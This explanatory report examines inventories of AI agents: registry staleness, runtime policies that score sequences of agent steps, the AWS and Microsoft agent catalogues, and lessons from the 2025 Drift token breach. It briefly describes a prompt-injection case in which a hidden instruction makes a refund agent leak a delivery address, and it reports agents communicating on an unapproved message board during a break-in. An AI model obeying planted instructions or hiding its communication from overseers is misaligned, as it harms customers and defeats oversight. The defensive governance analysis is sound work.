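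Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, gives good reason to doubt that all agents change equally often. Bharti followed the public MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 1.5% of its entries changed on a typical day. If these changes had been spread randomly across entries, about 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days, but only 12% did. Three quarters of the servers never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. The study measured changes to registry entries, not to live tool lists, but changes to agents' permissions may well be similarly uneven.

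When permission changes are concentrated in a subset of agents, the average looks much better, but the entries for those agents are still wrong about 90% of the time with monthly corrections and 99% with yearly ones. A yearly review, which many practitioners use for their impact assessments, would be close to useless for these agents.

Checking only the agents that changed most in the past could miss many later changes. When Bharti tested this approach on the registry, re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 27% of the known servers that changed next. Roughly half of all the servers that changed were too new to have any history. New servers also changed more often. In a group that Bharti followed throughout, the rate of change fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth. If agents behave similarly, an organisation should check an agent's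 entry most often just after the agent launches.

Bharti instead recommends re-checking an entry whenever its hash changes, and periodically re-checking every entry in case a change was missed. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code. For the registry's roughly 19,000 entries, about 39 changed descriptions would need re-checking each day, and a weekly check of every entry would add about 2,700 a day. Software has to do most of this work, because even at one minute per agent, a daily check of 1,000 agents would take an employee almost 17 hours.

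### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

Even if the refund agent's entry is always correct, the permissions it lists can be unsafe in combination. Looking up orders, reading customers' messages and searching the web are each reasonable alone, but a stranger could hide an instruction in a message that makes the agent look up an order and put the delivery address into a web search.

The sequence of steps also matters, even when the agent's permissions stay the same. The agent's search for a recall can contain the address from the order only if the agent looks up the order first.

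Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, develop this into a formal argument. They describe an agent's work on a task as a path, P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which each step has a type, an input and an output. Before the agent takes a new step, a policy estimates the probability that the step would break a particular rule:

π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent with its registered details, Pᵢ is the path so far, and s* is the proposed step. Σ holds relevant facts about the organisation's other agents, such as which of them have read confidential files.

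Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It depends only on the agent and the type of step, returning 0 if the step is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 otherwise. Since it ignores Pᵢ, it treats a web search the same way whether or not the agent has just read an order. An inventory of permissions is essentially this list of allowed actions, so it has the same limitation. Instructions to the model do not count as a policy because they cannot block a step. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that an organisation can enforce a rule about earlier steps only while the agent is running.

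One of their example policies scores any step that sends data outside. It divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far by the highest possible level. If the shop rated a delivery address 3 on a scale up to 4, a web search would score 0 before the agent had read any customer data and 0.75 after it had read the address. The system then combines the scores of all its policies:

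v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If a second policy scored the same search at 0.2 and the others at 0, v would be 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8. The system would let the search through, pause it for an employee's approval or block it, depending on the thresholds the shop chose. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a fixed limit.

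The central claim is hard to dispute, since a check that ignores earlier steps cannot enforce a rule about them. Its practical importance depends on the agent. The refund agent reads private data and then sends an email in almost every case, so a simple rule against that sequence would stop its normal work. The shop avoids most of the risk of leaking data by limiting the email tool to the address on the order. A narrow agent may therefore need few rules about sequences of steps, while an office assistant that can open every file and write to anyone would need many more.

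The formulas also make the scores look more exact than they are. The formula for v gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent, which they aren't when two policies react to the same delivery address. If ten policies each gave a harmless step a score of 0.1, the combined score would be 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block steps that no single policy would, and that nobody has yet calibrated the scores against real violations. Their paper reports no experiments, and all three of them work with Kyvvu, a company developing such a system.

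An inventory is still necessary alongside checks of this kind. The proposed system needs a registered record of each agent's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, and several of its policies are based only on that record.

### The AWS and Microsoft catalogues

Large cloud companies already offer catalogues of agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened its Agent Registry for trial in April 2026, and AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* dates the full release to 6 August. Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, its product for managing agents.

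| | AWS Agent Registry | Microsoft Agent 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in automatically | Tool definitions and descriptions, from an address that a team supplies | Entries for Microsoft's own agents and for agents built in Copilot Studio; some agents found on Windows computers |
| Declared by people | The address, or the whole record | Agents that the customer registers itself |
| Checked by people | Security, compliance and quality of the description, if the organisation requires a review | Requests awaiting approval; agents without owners |
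| Likely to stay unseen | Agents that no team registers | Agents outside the accounts, platforms and devices that Microsoft's software covers |

According to AWS (2026), the registry gives teams "complete visibility into their AI landscape", but this can only be true of agents that somebody has registered. The registry is partly a catalogue where developers look for existing tools before building new ones. Its records can describe MCP servers and skills as well as agents, so the number of records is not the number of agents. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that AWS still planned to add automatic indexing of agents at deployment and data on how often people used them.

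Automatic synchronization could record the wrong tools for an agent. AWS's *Synchronize records from external sources* explains that the registry connects to the address supplied, using the team's credentials, and extracts the tool definitions. An MCP server may present different tools to different credentials. If the team supplied an administrator's token, the record could list tools that the refund agent cannot call. If the token had fewer scopes than the agent's own, the record could omit an important tool that the agent can call.

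AWS's *Curating the registry* describes curators as gatekeepers who approve or reject records, but AWS's *Concepts and terminology* says that each registry's settings determine whether records need manual review. A curator who reviews the refund agent's record can see what its tools do, but would have to check the system that issued the agent's token to find out whether the token is too broad.

Microsoft's software automatically registers agents from Microsoft and Copilot Studio, so the employee who built one does not have to register it. The registry also covers what Microsoft calls "shadow agents", which employees use without telling the IT department. Administrators see a list of agents without owners, which would help after an employee left.

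Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its search of Windows devices would start with OpenClaw, an agent that people run locally, and later cover others such as Claude Code. The search depends on recognising particular programs, so it could miss a new or home-made agent. It could also miss an agent on a private phone, or one that a supplier runs with an employee's password.

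The catalogues themselves can also change. AWS customers who used the trial version had to migrate their records, and support for the old version was due to end on 30 October 2026. Entra Diff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, advises organisations to plan to register their agents again if they used an earlier registry's programming interface. A company that relies on such a product should keep a copy of its inventory elsewhere.

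### Three ways to keep entries current

An organisation can generate entries from the systems that hold an agent's settings, compare entries with runtime logs, or refuse credentials to agents without a correct entry. The table shows whether each method would detect the changes described above.

| Change | Generated entries | Comparison with logs | Condition for credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment company adds a tool | Yes, if the software fetches the list with the agent's own token | Only after the agent uses it | Only if the check includes the tool list |
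| The refund agent's token gains a scope | Yes | Only after the agent uses it | Yes, before the agent gets the new token |
| The employee whose rights an agent borrows gets a new folder | Not from the token or its scopes | Only after the agent opens the folder | No |
| The delivery-claims agent gains an email tool | Yes, if the software follows links between entries | Only if one trace covers both agents | For the delivery-claims agent, but not necessarily for the refund agent |
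| Someone runs an unregistered agent with their own password | No | Perhaps, but the agent looks like the employee | No |

### Generating entries from configuration

Copying an agent's settings into the inventory is the obvious remedy for slow manual updates. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing a hash of the agent's definition at registration and recalculating it at the start of every task. If someone has added a tool or revised the agent's instructions, the hashes differ and the agent needs a new registration. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds would discover the change before the agent processed the next claim.

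This works best for settings that the shop controls. If the shop's configuration contains only the address of the payment company's server, the hash stays the same when the server adds a tool. The shop can include the latest tool list in the hash, but the server's behavior can still change while its description stays the same. Servers may also attach notes on how a tool behaves. The MCP specification requires an agent's software to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the same rule should apply to an inventory.

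*ProbeID* proposes sending each tool fixed test requests and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7% in a simulated attack where servers started out harmless and later turned hostile. The method suits lookup tools much better than the refund tool, because every realistic test of the refund tool would pay somebody money.

Automatic copies can be out of date from the start. Bharti runs an automatic scanner that judges registry descriptions, and examined 18,543 of its judgments. In 747 (4%), the scanner had judged a text that the registry no longer published. About half of these texts were already outdated when the scanner read them, because its copy of the registry lagged behind. Only 13 of the 747 judgments had passed their expiry date. These figures come from one scanner, but they are a reason not to trust the date of the last update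 in an inventory.

Software cannot copy an agent's purpose, or the reason it needs a tool, from a settings file, so an employee still has to judge new permissions. To save time, the software could update the inventory by itself when a description is reworded and alert an employee only when an agent gains a tool, a scope or a recipient.

### Comparing entries with runtime logs

A log can reveal a tool or recipient that is missing from the inventory. The July 2026 version of MCP standardised the labels that link the separate records of one task, so a trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's software through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the refund agent's trace included a translation company that was not in its inventory entry, either the entry would be wrong or the agent would be doing something it should not.

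The trace stops at the first program that doesn't pass on the labels and share its records. An outside search company has no particular reason to show the shop what happens to a query on its servers. The comparison also happens too late to prevent a disclosure, since a monitor can alert the shop within seconds but only after the customer's address has been sent.

Some companies sell software that turns traces into compliance records. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe one such product in *Traccia*. Most of them helped develop it at Algen.AI. The product adds hashes to the records so that later tampering can be detected. They acknowledge that recording an agent's actions does not in itself stop unwanted behaviour.

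An organisation can also use logs to find and remove permissions that an agent never uses, but it has to compare the log with the scopes of the agent's token. If the shop's refund agent has never opened the staff mailbox, its log has no entry to show that it has access.

The shop also has to decide how long a permission can go unused before it withdraws it. Suppose the agent needs web search about once a year, at random times, to check a product recall. The chance that it makes no search in a given six months is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so a six-month limit would probably take away a permission the agent still needed. This may be acceptable if an employee can quickly restore the permission, but it could be dangerous for an agent that handles rare emergencies.

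A longer log would give a more reliable answer but would contain more personal data. Kaptein and colleagues recommend two levels of storage. Many employees could read the basic facts of each step, but only people investigating an incident could open the contents. At the basic level, the shop might record that the agent sent an email at 14:02 and that the recipient matched the order. It would not need the email's text to check the inventory.

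Even the basic facts are personal data if the shop can link them to a customer through an order number, so it has to limit how long it keeps them too. It could delete the order numbers after six months and keep monthly totals for each tool. Those totals would be enough to identify most unused permissions.

### Making registration a condition of receiving credentials

An agent can't do much without credentials, so a good time to check its inventory entry is when a system issues them. Under the MCP authorization rules, an agent's software must obtain a client ID before it can receive a token. A newer extension lets a company's identity provider, the system that logs employees in, decide which software may reach which MCP servers for which users. According to Descope, a company that sells login software, employees then see no individual consent screens. The company could configure its identity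 provider to refuse any agent without a complete inventory entry.

As with a whitelist of tools, the great advantage is that somebody would notice a gap in the inventory, because the agent would stop working. A token's lifetime also becomes the interval T in the staleness model. If tokens expired after a day, the provider compared each agent's settings with its entry before renewal, and those settings changed once a month, entries would be out of date about 2% of the time. This assumes that the provider can see every relevant setting, but it cannot see when someone shares another folder with an employee.

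Some agents would bypass the check. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and local servers take their credentials from the computer they run on. An employee can also give an agent a password or let it work in a browser where the employee is already logged in. A client ID identifies a piece of software, which might run one agent or many. Applicants also describe themselves when they register, and an MCP proposal on long-lasting tokens warns that a malicious applicant could make false claims to obtain such a token. It suggests that the issuer do its own checks.

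If the registry or the identity provider broke down, the check would fail, and the shop would have to stop its agents or let them work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default wherever the law requires a guarantee. The shop's staff could pay refunds by hand for an afternoon, but a hospital would need a better backup.

A strict check may also encourage employees to declare too much. If every new permission stopped the agent until somebody approved it, it would make sense for a busy employee to request all mailboxes at the start. The entry would then match the token, but both would be too broad. Comparing the permissions with the logs after a few months would reveal this, so the two methods work better together.

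Slow approval would do even more damage. Entries in the Dutch tax administration's record sometimes waited two years, and employees facing such a delay would probably run their agents from personal accounts, where the shop could not see them. The shop could reduce delays by letting software approve any change that only removes access. An employee with the authority to refuse would decide on new tools, recipients and scopes, ideally within a day.

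## The 2025 Drift breach and what an inventory would have shown

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to copy customer data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connect to their accounts with other services. Several of the companies have since described how they found and closed their Drift connections. An inventory might have led some of them to withdraw a token they no longer needed. It could not have stopped the theft on its own, and afterwards it would mainly have helped companies find the less obvious connections.

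### The theft

Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, owns Drift. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where it keeps support requests and customers' contact details. Drift held tokens for many companies' Salesforce accounts, so anyone who broke into its systems could get into many of those accounts at once.

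The dates below come from the security notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and Cloudflare's (2025) account to its customers.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders download code from Salesloft's account on GitHub; they later enter Drift's cloud systems and take customers' tokens |
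| 8–18 August | They use the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to get into a very small number of Google email accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies inform Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google adds the theft of email tokens and advises customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
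| 2 September | Cloudflare informs its own customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials for other systems. Support requests are a good place to find them because customers sometimes paste in passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

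Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to TechRadar, the attackers claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, though they had reasons to exaggerate. In September, CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that nearly 40 companies had disclosed that the attack involved them. The number that lost data remains uncertain, and at least one target, the login software company Okta, lost none.

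None of these accounts attributes the breach to Drift's AI. The thieves needed only the tokens, and they could have stolen tokens from an ordinary scheduling program in the same way. A company that inventoried only AI agents might also have left out Drift, which The Hacker News calls an "AI chat agent" but Cloudflare calls a chatbot.

### Tokens that companies no longer needed

The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July 2025, for reasons unrelated to security. Its token still worked in August, and the thieves used it to take customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that the company had planned to retire the token by the end of August and had waited to make sure that nothing was still using the connection.

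Zscaler evidently knew about the token, so it would have learned nothing new from an inventory entry. A rule attached to the entry might have helped if it had required the company to suspend every token for the product on the day it stopped using the product, and to restore a token only if something broke. The stolen token would then no longer have worked.

SpyCloud, another security company, was also a former customer whose token still worked. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* does not mention whether anyone there knew this. If the company had forgotten the token, an inventory could have prevented the loss, provided that somebody compared the entries with a list of current suppliers. This is probably the best case for having an inventory before the breach, but SpyCloud has not confirmed that it had forgotten the token.

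Commentary from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, describes such permissions as "set it and forget it" and recommends regular reviews. The cases of two former customers show that unneeded tokens existed, but not how many of the stolen tokens were unneeded.

An entry might also have exposed access that was too broad. At Cloudflare, the thieves first listed every type of record in the Salesforce account, then counted the accounts, contacts and users, and eventually copied the text of the support cases. If an entry had put "can read the text of support cases" next to "lets website visitors contact us", a careful reader might have asked why a chat product needed the old cases. An entry that just said "Salesforce: customer data" would not have prompted that question. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each integration the least access it needs and to keep administrator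 accounts away from suppliers. However, it has not said that its own Drift token was broader than necessary, and a chat product might have a good reason to look up a visitor's earlier requests.

Security questionnaires had also failed to reveal the danger. According to Curry, Drift's supplier had passed Zscaler's and probably hundreds of others. An inventory with a field for supplier checks would have correctly recorded that the supplier passed, but it would not have stopped the thieves from taking the token.

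Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would have helped less than one might expect, because the thieves also stole refresh tokens, which let software obtain new access tokens without anyone logging in again. A thief who takes both can keep renewing access, even if each access token expires after an hour.

Cloudflare responded to the breach by replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. In Cloudflare's case, about 109 hours passed between the thieves' first login and the start of the main export. A week has 168 hours, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling in that gap. That figure is optimistic because the export took just over three minutes, and thieves who expected to lose access would have hurried. They might also have stolen the replacement, because the intrusion at Drift lasted until 5 September, according to Mandiant, the Google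 security consultancy that Salesloft hired to investigate.

### What stopped the theft at Okta

The thieves also tried Okta's Drift token, but the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept the token only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the single most important control. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that Drift had made its address ranges available before the attack. Any customer could have copied these addresses into an inventory, but Salesforce would have kept accepting the token from anywhere until someone also entered them in its settings.

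Okta and Zscaler are useful to compare because the same attackers used tokens from the same product against both in the same month. The companies surely differ in other ways, and Okta has a reason to praise address limits because it sells security software, but Curry also named them as a lesson for Zscaler. Okta also used Gainsight, another product from which thieves stole Salesforce tokens that autumn, and reports that it again lost nothing.

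Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up the control can take days or weeks of testing, and many online services don't offer it. It would also have failed if the thieves had sent their requests from Drift's own servers, which they had broken into. Bradbury would prefer tokens that are cryptographically tied to the program that requested them, so that a copy doesn't work on the thief's machine.

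Companies without such controls had to detect the theft while it was happening. Microsoft (2026) writes that activity in the Gainsight thefts often looked the same as the integration's normal work and produced none of the usual login warnings. A list of permissions does not help detect this, because the thieves only did what the token allowed.

An entry that also listed expected behaviour could have been more useful. Salesloft states that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of IP addresses. The first login at Cloudflare, on 12 August, came from an address that Salesloft has since confirmed as malicious. Software that checked each login against Drift's real addresses in the entry could have raised an alarm more than four days before the main export. Cloudflare instead learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft, six days after the export. The thieves had deleted the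 export job to hide it, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the attack from the remaining logs.

Thieves used the same method again in June 2026 through Klue, a market intelligence product. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) lists among those affected the security company Tanium, which had already lost data through Drift. Tanium must at least have known by then that a supplier's token could expose its Salesforce records, but this did not prevent a second loss.

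### Finding the other connections

By the time customers learned of the breach, the thieves had the Salesforce data and Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens, so a faster search could not have prevented that theft. Customers still had to find out what else they had connected to Drift and warn anyone whose credentials were in the stolen text.

Salesloft first announced that the incident had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce, and that it had notified everyone affected. Both statements were too optimistic. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice, but it knew that it used Drift and investigated anyway. Its Salesforce account was untouched, but the thieves may have been able to read one mailbox that Elastic had connected through a separate feature, Drift Email. A few messages in it contained credentials that might still have worked, and Elastic warned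 the customers concerned.

This is the best documented case in which knowing about a connection made a difference. Elastic does not explain how it knew, and an employee's memory may have worked as well as a register. If a company's inventory had listed Drift in too little detail, for example only as a Salesforce integration, staff who relied on it and on Salesloft's first statements could have stopped investigating before they checked the mailbox.

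Some companies had connected Drift to other services with keys that they managed themselves. Salesloft could not revoke these keys, so each customer had to revoke them separately in every service. Salesloft directed customers to a page in Drift's settings that listed their connections. *Salesloft’s Drift Integration Security Incident Impacting Some PagerDuty Salesforce Data* (Parekh, 2025) reports that PagerDuty, which makes software for handling technical emergencies, received further instructions about such connections on 27 August. Nine days later, Salesloft took Drift offline and customers lost access to it, presumably including the settings page. After that, a company could have kept working from its own inventory, or from Salesloft's list if it had already copied it.

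Other companies searched much more widely. SpyCloud searched all its systems and cloud tools for remaining Salesloft or Drift connections. Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce account and reconnected them one by one with new credentials. A good inventory would probably have shortened SpyCloud's search, though the company does not report how long it took. It would have saved Cloudflare less work, because Cloudflare wanted new credentials for every product whether or not it had a list.

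An organisation's inventory of its own agents also doesn't cover the agents its suppliers use. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift when it learned of the problem on 23 August. It also had to check which of its vendors used Drift, because they might have put Workday's data in their own Salesforce accounts. Workday would have had to ask them even if it had listed all its own agents correctly.

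When a company learned of the breach is poor evidence of how good its records were. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, an unsigned compilation of company statements, gives 22 August for HackerOne, 26 August for Toast and 28 August for Pantheon. But HackerOne learned of the breach from Salesforce. Even a company with an excellent inventory would have had no reason to search for Drift until someone reported a problem.

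Cloudflare took another ten days to notify all its affected customers. It spent part of that time building tools to search the stolen text for credentials. An inventory could have shown its staff that Drift had access to support cases, but not which cases contained a password, so it would have saved little of the ten days. Deleting old cases sooner would have left less for the thieves to take and for Cloudflare to search.

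### Connections that nobody approved

Every company in this breach had approved Drift at some point, so an inventory could at least have listed it. An inventory lists only approved channels, so finding agents that use unapproved ones requires comparing it with logs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had communicated on an unapproved message board.

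People can also open such channels by mistake. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a second group of thieves, who phoned employees, pretended to be IT support, and talked them through approving a malicious app. The app then had access to the company's Salesforce data. Salesforce itself issued the app's tokens, so its activity could look like that of a trusted integration.

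A company could catch this app by comparing the apps connected to its Salesforce account with its inventory, but only if the inventory was fairly complete. If half of the company's legitimate apps were missing from the inventory, the malicious one would be easy to overlook among them.
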